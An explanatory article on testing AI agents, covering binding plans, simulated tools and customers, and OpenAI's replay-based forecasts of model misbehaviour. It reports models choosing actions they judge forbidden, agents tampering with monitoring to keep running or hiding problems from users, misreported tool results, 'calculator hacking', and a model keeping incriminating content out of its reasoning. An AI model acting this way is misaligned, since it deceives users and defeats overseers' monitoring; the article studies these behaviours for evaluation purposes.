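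However, the simplest form of binding, in which the agent writes a plan and sticks to it, raised success only from 48.0% to 55.6%. The more successful programs also divide up the work or let the agent revise its plan, so sticking to a plan can't account for all of their gains. Gains were smaller on other benchmarks. With the best of the four programs, DeepSeek-V4 rose from 36.0% to 44.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 3.8% to 5.7% on Mind2Web, where it scored 5.8% with no plan.

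Trying several plans also requires an environment the tester can reset. An agent in a game can search the kitchen three times and keep the best attempt, but a live refund agent can't do the same because each attempt could pay out real money.

An agent can succeed at a task without finishing its plan, or fail even after completing every step. When DeepSeek-V4 divided tasks into subgoals, it finished every planned step in 37.1% of tasks but succeeded in 84.0%, so in at least 46.9% of tasks it succeeded without finishing its plan. When it worked one step at a time, it finished its plan in every task but still failed in 37% of them.

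The main advantage of a binding plan for a reviewer is that the instructions they approve are the ones that will run. If the refund plan contains the line "refund amount = price from the lookup", and the harness itself copies the price into the refund call, the model gets no chance to write 4821. If the plan is only part of the prompt, the model may ignore what the reviewer approved. The programs that Oota and colleagues built fall between these cases. They guarantee the order of the steps, but the model still writes the individual actions, so it could fill in a wrong amount.

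However, a binding plan can be out of date by the second step. If the customer writes that she would rather have a new lamp, an agent with a fixed plan refunds her anyway. One solution is to let the agent stop and propose a new plan, and to check that plan before the agent continues. This takes longer, but it may be worthwhile for actions that are hard to undo, like a bank transfer.

### Calling an action forbidden and still choosing it

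A tester might skip the plan and ask the model whether an action is allowed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined whether the answer matches the action the model prefers in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They gave three open models the same situations in two forms. In one, the model answers ALLOW or BLOCK to a proposed action, and in the other, it chooses its next action from a list of tool calls.

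Each situation has a task, some facts and a set of tools in an imaginary workplace. In the main cases, the tool works but the stated policy forbids its use. For example, a user might ask the agent to send a customer file to a partner company when the customers haven't consented.

Chen and colleagues counted how often a model correctly judged the action as forbidden but still preferred it to the alternatives. This happened in 16 of 60 test cases with Qwen3-32B, 35 with Mistral-Small-3.2 and all 60 with Gemma3-27B. A test that scored only judgements would have given Gemma3-27B a perfect score on these cases.

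The study measures preference from the model's probabilities. For each tool call $a$ on the list, $\ell(a)$ is the average log probability of the tokens in that call. The preference for the forbidden call $a_t$ over the set of alternatives $A$ is then

$$m = \ell(a_t) - \log \sum_{a \in A} e^{\ell(a)}$$

A higher $m$ means a stronger preference for the forbidden call. Averaging over tokens keeps long calls from scoring lower just because of their length, but the preferred call then isn't always the one the model is most likely to write. Suppose the forbidden call has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, and an alternative has 5 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. The forbidden call has the better average, but the model would write it in full about 12% of the time and the alternative about 33% of the time.

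Gemma's 60 out of 60 does not mean it would break the rules every time in real use, because no tools ran in these tests and the model could choose only from a fixed list. The 60 cases are variations on three kinds of rule, 20 for each, so they provide less evidence than 60 unrelated situations would. All three models date from 2025 and are fairly small, with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Larger or newer models may be more consistent. The result does show that a correct answer to "Is this allowed?" is not enough to tell what a model will choose.

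The researchers then tried to strengthen the link between judgement and action. When they altered the models' internal activity to push the judgement strongly towards BLOCK, the preferred action barely changed. But when they wrote "Safety judgment: BLOCK" in the prompt just before the choice of action, all three models shifted clearly away from the forbidden call. An agent might therefore behave better if it writes down its judgement before it acts, although in this experiment the researchers supplied the label.

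A developer can also take the choice away from the model by having the harness ask for a judgement before every refund and refuse to run the tool when the answer is BLOCK. The model's preference for the forbidden call then no longer matters, but the accuracy of the judgement does. A planning-only test can measure that accuracy directly if the harness asks the same question in the same way.

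## Simulated tools, environments and users

A planning-only test ends before anything responds to the agent. In a simulation, the agent gets responses from ordinary code, from a language model that makes up tool results, or from a language model that plays the user.

### One turn in each kind of simulation

In a coded environment, programmers write working tools and connect them to a test database. Suppose the refund agent requests a 39-dollar refund on order 4821. The harness passes the request to the test version of the refund tool, which finds the order, saves a refund record and returns "refund issued". If the agent looks up the order again, the lookup tool reads the same database and shows the refund. The tester can restore the database after each run so that every run starts from the same state.

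τ-bench's tools work this way. At the end of a conversation, the benchmark compares the database with the one correct final version for that task, and checks that the agent's messages contain the information the task requires. A coded environment can only do what its programmers thought of. If the real refund service rejects expired cards and the test version doesn't, the tester never sees how the agent handles a rejection.

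Writing such tools takes time, so some testers have a second language model invent the results. When the agent requests the refund, the harness sends the second model the request, a description of the tool and an account of what has happened so far. The second model replies with something like "Refund of $39 issued, reference R-118", but no refund code runs and the reference number is made up. The state exists only as text, either in a written record that the second model updates at each step or in the conversation, from which it must infer the current state each time.

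An early example was ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023 to look for risky agent behaviour without building each tool. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent set-up, in which the agent reads about its situation and picks an action from a fixed list. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out the consequences, updates the situation and writes what the agent sees next. This continues until the agent picks an action that ends the episode or runs out of steps.

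To simulate a customer, the tester gives a model written instructions that the agent never sees, such as "Your lamp from order 4821 arrived broken and you want your money back." When the agent asks for the order number, the harness passes the question to the customer model, which writes the next message. The customer model has only its instructions and the conversation so far to work from. If the agent asks whether the shade or the base is broken, the model has to invent an answer or say that it doesn't know.

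τ-bench has both a coded environment and a simulated customer, so a wrong refund can result from an error by the agent, a misleading message from the customer model, or a fault in the benchmark's code.

### Four sources of the gap

The paper by Liu and colleagues that defines the gap between simulated and real scores divides its causes into observation, action, transition and reward. For the refund agent, they could look like this:

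| Source | In the simulation | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Customers write clear English | Some make typos or write in Chinese |
| Action | The agent has one refund tool | It has several with similar names |
| Transition | The refund tool always answers | The payment service sometimes times out |
| Reward | Only correct refunds count | Slow or expensive runs also cost money |

If a payment service times out after it has already paid a customer, an agent that simply repeats the request pays the customer twice. A simulation in which every tool call returns a response would never expose this error.

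Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation gap with error rates from *Lost in Execution*, Luo and colleagues' 2026 study of tool calls in several languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
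| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

GPT-5's error rate rises from 13.5% to 28.5% when the requests are in Chinese instead of English. The models often understand the request and choose the right tool, but enter a value in the customer's language. For example, an agent might enter the Chinese word for "damaged" as the reason for a refund when the tool accepts only the English word.

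Suppose a company tests GPT-5 only in English, but a share $q$ of its real customers write in Chinese. If these error rates carry over, the test overstates the agent's success by $15q$ percentage points, or 3 points when $q$ is 20%.

The test could also lead the company to choose the wrong model. In English, Granite makes far fewer errors than GPT-5. With a share $q$ of Chinese requests, their error rates in per cent are

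$$4.0 + 36.5q \quad \text{and} \quad 13.5 + 15.0q,$$

which are equal when $q$ is about 0.44. Above that share GPT-5 is the better choice, which an English-only simulation can't show. Both sets of rates come from a benchmark, however, so they show how much the language of a request can matter, not how far a simulation is from a live service.

### Right replies and wrong records

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can simulate coded tools, using 400 tool calls from 167 coded environments. For each call, a model received the complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. It had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state. Liu and colleagues ran the code to get the correct answers. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the real one exactly, and the state only if it matched in full.

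GPT-5.4 always got the state right on the 100 calls that changed nothing. On the 300 that changed something, it gave the right reply 75.7% of the time but got the state right only 22.7% of the time, so at least 53% of those calls ended with a right reply and a wrong state. None of the other six models got the state right on more than 23.0% of those 300 calls.

| Changes to the state | GPT-5.4: right reply | GPT-5.4: right state |
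|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 60% |
| 2 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 82% | 36% |
| 4 | 70% | 24% |
| 5 | 74% | 2% |
| 6 | 74% | 8% |
| 7 to 12 | 74% | 26% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive changes. A call that blocks ten days in a property's calendar makes ten changes that all follow one pattern, so they are easier to predict than five unrelated changes.

One of the harder calls checks a one-time password and should update five fields. Six of the seven models wrote the right reply, but none got all five fields right. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GLM-5 replied correctly but didn't update the field that records whether the password was verified. If a later tool checked that field, it would reject a user the simulation had just accepted.

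The agent sees only the simulator's reply, so it can't tell when the simulator's state is wrong. Suppose the simulator returns "refund issued" but doesn't record the refund. When the customer asks whether the money is on its way, the agent looks up the order, finds no refund and issues another. The test then penalises the agent for a double refund, even though it acted sensibly on what it saw. Simulator errors can also hide a real fault. If the agent carelessly refunds an order twice and the simulator fails to record the first refund, the final record looks correct.

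Such errors can build up over a run. If each step changed one item, and each change independently had GPT-5.4's 60% chance of being recorded correctly, the whole record would be right after five steps only 8% of the time. A person reading the transcript could easily miss the errors, because each reply looks fine by itself.

The paper may understate how often models still give the right reply when they get the state wrong. For calls with three or more changes, it reports a rate of 50–64% across four models, including GPT-5.4, but its tables imply at least 69% for GPT-5.4.

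On the other hand, the scoring is very strict. In the password example, one of the five fields is the time of the check, which a model can't determine without running the code. A timestamp that is a second off would rarely affect the agent, but it makes the whole state count as wrong. The main results also come from models running without extended reasoning.

In other ways, the benchmark is easier than ordinary simulation. The models had the tool's code and a correct record before every call, so a mistake on one call couldn't affect later calls. A tester who has the code can usually run it instead of simulating it. Invented results are most useful where no code exists, but then the tester has no correct state to compare them with and can only check whether the replies are consistent with each other.

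### Simulated customers compared with people

Two studies from 2026 had people take the place of τ-bench's simulated customer.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 451 in the United States | About 340 in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Tasks | 165 airline and retail tasks | 18 retail tasks |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Customer models | 31 | 4 |

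Seshadri and colleagues first compared the four customer models on all 115 retail tasks, keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This spread of almost 9 points is as large as many differences between competing agents. Each figure averages only three runs, so the 95% interval for the difference between the two Claude models is about 1 to 17 points. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the benchmark's tasks during training.

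They then used GPT-4o as the customer for the comparison with people. As described earlier, simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. To keep such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues calculated an expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. The ECE was 15.1 points for participants in the United States, although overall success rates were fairly close (45.2% with people and 50.0% in simulation).

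The ECE can't be negative, so chance differences always push it up, and even two groups of people will not get an ECE of zero. Zhou and colleagues collected three separate sets of human conversations on the same tasks, and the ECE between these sets averaged 8.1 points. It was 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the customer and 17.2 with GPT-5.1. They also grouped tasks by difficulty using each task's average result across all the customer models, so a few unlucky runs had less effect on the grouping.

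The result for GPT-4o is surprisingly good, because it did not talk much like a person:

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and revealed other details only when asked. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. Zhou and colleagues argue that cooperative simulated customers make the agent's job too easy, which fits the agent's higher success rates with most of the general-purpose models. But GPT-4o's low ECE shows that a customer model can sound unlike people and still give a reasonable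 estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

A customer model is less useful for judging how pleasant the conversation was. GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone and 40.0% to the customer alone. For conversations with human customers, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who worked only from simulated failures might spend too much time on the agent's tool calls and too little on helping confused customers.

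Some of the human failures probably come from the role-play. Participants had to remember instructions like "if the exact bottle is not available, accept a different material", and forgetting one can make the final database wrong and fail the task. Real customers know what they want, and if they change their minds, the agent does nothing wrong by following the new request. They might therefore do better than these participants.

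Zhou and colleagues' quality control could have the opposite effect. They used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants played their roles badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject confused or impatient customers, the customers who remained were easier to serve than the full group, and the measured gap was too small.

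### What simulation does well

Simulation lets a tester put an agent in a dangerous situation that would be unethical to create for real. Wang and colleagues simulated conflicts in healthcare, finance, coding and cybersecurity. In some conflicts, the agent could keep itself running by tampering with a monitoring system, and in others it could please its user by hiding a problem. Most of the ten models they tested had misalignment rates above 65%.

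These rates do not show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary work. Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite each scenario until the conflict was sharp enough, and half of the actions on the agent's list were harmful. The model with the highest rate, Gemini 3 Flash at over 98%, also wrote the scenarios and played the environment. A model that recognises the scenario as a test may behave differently too. To estimate the real rate of harm, a company also needs to know how often such situations arise:

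$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation})$$

For example, if a conflict of this kind arises in 1 of every 100,000 tasks and the agent acts harmfully in 65% of them, harm occurs about once in 154,000 tasks. A live test would need about 460,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing harm at least once, and that harm would be real. Simulation can estimate the 65% rate with fairly little effort, but the 1 in 100,000 rate has to come from real use or an informed guess.

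A simulation also lets the tester change one thing and keep the rest the same, which a live log does not. Seshadri and colleagues tried this by telling the customer model to use polite words sparingly. The success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level.

They take these moves as evidence that the estimates are sensitive to the prompt, but chance could easily produce many of them. Each task's level depends on five runs. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 60%, two sets of five runs will give different levels about 75% of the time, even with the same prompt. A controlled comparison needs many more runs, which is feasible because simulated runs cost little.

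More runs reduce only the random error. In the invented example from the start, the refund agent scored 92% in simulation and 83% in real use. With 20,000 simulated conversations, the margin of error on the 92% would be about 0.4 points, but the score would still be 9 points higher than in real use.

An error that raises two agents' scores equally matters less when comparing them. Zhou and colleagues consider simulators valuable for broad comparisons of models and for fast, repeatable experiments. However, each study tested only one agent with people, so neither shows whether simulation ranks agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues also tested five of the customer models with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their ranking stayed largely the same, but the researchers did not collect new human conversations with that agent.

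### Reducing the gap

One remedy from robotics is to vary the simulation instead of trying to copy reality perfectly. Engineers train a robot under many kinds of lighting and sensor noise so that it can cope with conditions they didn't predict. For language-model agents, Liu and colleagues, in their paper on the four sources of the gap, suggest adding typos, rephrased requests, other languages and distracting tools. The correct action stays the same, so any drop in the score shows which changes confuse the agent.

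They do not test this proposal, and the robotics methods they cite are mainly for training. Training on varied conditions can make an agent more robust, but if the company uses those conditions for testing, it still has to know how common each one is before it can predict an overall success rate from the scores.

Testers can similarly inject tool failures, for example by making the refund tool time out on the first call or return only part of its answer, and watch what the agent does next. A careful agent would check whether the payment went through before trying again. The test is fair only if the simulator tracks whether the first call paid. A coded environment can do that reliably, but *EnvSimBench*'s results suggest that an invented one often would not. Liu and colleagues also propose such failures, but have not measured whether agents that pass these tests do better in real use.

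Liu and colleagues trained a small model to simulate tools by predicting their replies and state changes. It got the state right on 45.3% of the 400 calls in *EnvSimBench*, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models, but on only 2% of calls with five state changes. A more promising approach may be to let ordinary code keep the records and use a model only to write text, such as a product review or an email. OpenAI's tool simulator moves partway toward this by giving the model read-only access to some real resources.

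Telling a customer model to behave more like a person had mixed results when Zhou and colleagues tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They asked the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Some habits moved closer to those of people. For example, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty, which had been about right at 7%, rose to 13%, and the ECE worsened from 18 to 29 points.

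Giving the customer a nationality also had mixed effects. When Seshadri and colleagues added a local name and city to the instructions, the ECE improved by 7.9 points for India, worsened by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. Zhou and colleagues also tested four models trained to imitate people, but the agent succeeded less often with them than with people, probably because the models were bad at following the task instructions.

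The most direct remedy is to measure the error on a small human sample and subtract it. The tester runs every task in simulation, has people complete a random subset, and calculates

$$\hat{\psi}_r = s_{\text{all}} - (s_{\text{subset}} - h_{\text{subset}})$$

Here $s$ and $h$ are the success rates in simulation and with people. If the agent scores 92% on all simulated tasks, and on the subset scores 91% in simulation but 80% with people, the corrected estimate is 81%. With 100 human conversations, its margin of error is about 8 points, and reducing that to 4 would take about 400. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar human check, with easy and hard tasks from each domain. They also advise using separate human conversations to improve the simulator and to evaluate it, since the simulator may match the conversations it was tuned on better than it matches new customers.

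Calibrating a simulator against real users corrects its estimates only for people like those in the sample. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after they accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Its cause is unclear, because the two groups' messages were similar in length and politeness. If a company calibrated its simulator only on the first group, its estimate for the second would be about 11 percentage points too high.

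## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A company that already runs an agent has a record of what its customers wrote, so it does not have to imitate them. OpenAI's deployment simulation, introduced earlier, uses such a record to test a new model before release. OpenAI published its results for ChatGPT in June 2026.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose the refund company wants to replace its model. With OpenAI's method, it would do the following:

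1. Pick customer messages at random from recent conversations with the old model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add them to the list of known ones.
5. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, have a grader model label every reply, and record the rates as the forecast.
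6. After release, grade real conversations with the same prompts and compare the rates with the forecast.

The conversation is recorded and the model call is live. Tools are simulated only in the tests on coding agents. In the ChatGPT tests, the new model worked in a set-up that resembled production. The conversation ends with the new model's reply because nobody answers it.

The recording includes the old model's replies, so the new model may have to continue a conversation that its own replies would not have produced. For example, if the old model asked for a photograph of the lamp, the new model receives the customer's answer to that request, even if it would have issued the refund immediately.

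Williams and colleagues write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate at which model $X$ misbehaves when it continues conversations from model $Y$'s deployment, and $r(X)$ for its rate in real use. To forecast GPT-5.4's rate in real use, $r(\text{5.4})$, they measured $r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.2})$, because GPT-5.2 was the previous model.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

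These are six of the forecasts, with all rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreports or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presents as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
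| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The simulation did correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the test set-up more realistic and registered its main forecasts on 20 April. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results, so the results could not have influenced the forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

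### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

OpenAI's usual safety tests include a set of hard prompts, real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

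The simulation correctly predicted all of these large changes that the hard prompts did, and five more. Three of those five concern extremist content. The hard prompts had drawn no unsafe answers on extremism from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation has only a small lead, with 9 of 10 cases correct against 7 of 10 for the hard prompts.

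In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times. Some of those changes may be due to chance, and a mistake about a small change does less harm. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 74% of the time and the hard prompts 59%. The list of key points in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the simulation's success rate as 92% without mentioning that this covers only the large changes.

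Forecasts of improvement deserve particular caution. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that seven of the 20 behaviours would become less common by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the seven became more common, though two of those rose by no more than about 20%.

### How close were the rates?

The study measures the error of a forecast as a ratio:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{real}}}, \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

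OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.67 per 100,000 when the real rate is 10. It says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, and any method that ranks the common kinds above the rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both methods, but the worst error is 21 for the simulation and about 5 for GPT-5.2's rates.

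Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test against this simple assumption. It scores a forecast rate $p$ by

$$-\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of real replies graded and $K$ is the number that showed the behaviour. A lower score means that the forecast made the real count more probable. The simulation scored better than the old rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but slightly worse on average. To see whether chance could explain the result, the team considered every way of swapping the two methods' scores within the 20 behaviours. About two-thirds of the swaps would have favoured the simulation at least as much as the real scores did (p = 0.66). The study therefore gives no support for the claim that the simulation beats "same rate as the last model".

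A few behaviours largely determine the result of this test, because the same error counts more on a common behaviour than on a rare one. The simulation gained a lot on misreported tool results but lost slightly more than that on fabricated facts (the fifth row of the table). Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation forecast better than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Part of that contrast is automatic, because the more a rate changes, the worse the old rate is as a forecast. Still, the old rates can never predict a large change, which is what a developer most wants to know about.

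The evidence that the simulation gives better rates than the hard prompts is also fairly weak. Hard prompts don't directly give a rate for real use, so the team estimated one for each kind of content by fitting a line to the results of three earlier models. A line fitted to three points can be far off, and for illegal but non-violent acts it gave 0.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4. The simulation beat this method for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047), but the team corrected a programming error in the comparison after seeing the real results and says the test should not count as confirmation. With the forecasts from 6 March, the only ones made before the release, the simulation did not clearly beat either alternative (p = 0.13 against the hard prompts and 0.64 against the old rates).

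To the team's credit, both corrections it made after seeing the results weakened the case for its own method. One fixed a rate for GPT-5.2, mistyped as 74 instead of 267.7, that had made the simulation look better than it was.

### Finding misbehaviour that nobody expected

A forecast covers only the behaviours on its list, so searching for new ones matters as much as estimating rates. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Replaying old GPT-5 conversations could reveal it even if those conversations didn't contain it, because the new model writes its own replies. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed the behaviour before release.

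This is a single retrospective success on an easy case, since, according to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour, so there was none for the simulation to miss. The team concludes that no new kind occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000 conversations. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases, and almost certainly at least ten. The conclusion assumes that the team's search would always find a behaviour that appears ten times, and the only evidence for that is calculator hacking.

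### Old conversations or a faulty test set-up?

The forecast for GPT-5.4 could have failed either because people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they asked GPT-5.2, or because the test set-up differed from the real ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4, which gives a third rate, $r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.4})$.

| Comparison | What differs | Source of error |
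|---|---|---|
| $r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.4})$ with $r(\text{5.4})$ | The test set-up and production | Set-up |
| $r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.2})$ with $r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.4})$ | Older and newer conversations | Conversations |
| $r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.2})$ with $r(\text{5.4})$ | Both | Full forecast error |

The two sources multiply to give the full error:

$$\frac{r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.2})}{r(\text{5.4})} = \frac{r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.2})}{r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.4})} \times \frac{r(\text{5.4} \to \text{5.4})}{r(\text{5.4})}$$

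Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 in real use, 10 times when the model replays its own conversations, and 15 times when it replays the older ones. The replay set-up cuts the rate to a third of its real value, but using the older conversations raises it by half. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the real rate.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies through different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on how the model uses its browser, so a small difference in that tool could plausibly change the rate a lot.

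OpenAI considers this good news, since engineers can repair a test set-up more easily than they can predict what people will ask. That seems right for this release, but the older conversations had an easy test, because the GPT-5.2 sample ended in January and the GPT-5.4 sample began in mid-March, leaving people little time to change their habits. The comparison between older and newer conversations also used the faulty set-up, which could have hidden a difference between them if it suppressed a behaviour almost completely.

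A developer can measure the full split only after release, because it requires conversations with the new model. But the developer can check the set-up earlier, using the model already in service. Suppose the refund company's current model pays the wrong amount in 5% of real conversations but only 2% of replays. The replays are evidently missing something, such as confusing order records, so the forecast of the new model's error rate will probably be too low as well.

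The choice of older conversations can matter too. Williams and colleagues drew theirs from a long period to cover seasonal changes. Because misbehaviour rates varied so much within a single deployment, they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

### Imitating the tools of a coding agent

A chat reply may need no tools, but a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request. It reads and edits files and contacts other services, and each result depends on the state of the computer at that moment. OpenAI can't recreate all of these conditions exactly, and it doesn't want an untested model working on its live systems.

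Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4, and had the unreleased GPT-5.5 redo the last turn. The tool simulator had four aids:

- It could see the original session. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as GPT-5.4, the simulator could return the recorded result, including failures such as a lost connection. These failures matter because they often provoke misbehaviour.
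- It had a copy of the code from the time of the session. It could run any command that didn't need a network or other outside systems and return the real output.
- It could search a database of calls and results from other sessions to see what a tool's replies normally look like.
- It had read-only access to network services, so it could look up what a request would probably have returned.

With these aids, the simulator can take some results from the recording and get others by running real code, so it has to invent only the results that neither can supply. This avoids much of the trouble language models have keeping track of state. For example, if the agent edits a file and runs the tests, the copied code can produce the actual test result.

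To measure realism, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. This judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Each aid helped by itself, and the benefits added up.

The score near 50% shows that the simulated sessions no longer contained clues this judge could use, but it may reflect weaknesses in the judge as well as the quality of the simulator. The team had improved the instructions for both over eight rounds, but the judge's ability was still limited. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so a better judge might have told them apart by the agent's style, however good the tools were.

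A simulated ending can also look realistic but be wrong. If the simulator reports that a backup succeeded when it would have failed, the transcript looks normal, but the agent never faces the problem that might have led it to misbehave. The original session helps the simulator least when the new model acts differently from the old one, and those sessions may be the most informative about the new model.

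OpenAI tested the simulation more directly by having GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions with imitated tools. The rates of misbehaviour matched those in real use "just about, within error bars". This supports the simulator for a model OpenAI already had data on. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't report whether GPT-5.5 did so in real sessions.

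OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, as they did in the original study, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour they missed.

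The simulator also has to improve along with the models it tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent tool replies can reveal an artificial environment and change how a model behaves. In the ChatGPT tests, GPT-5.2 judged simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as it did real ones, but those results don't apply to long sessions with simulated tools.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

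Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

The average error was 2.44 with the public WildChat data, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The public data therefore help somewhat in predicting which model is safer, but not much in any single comparison.

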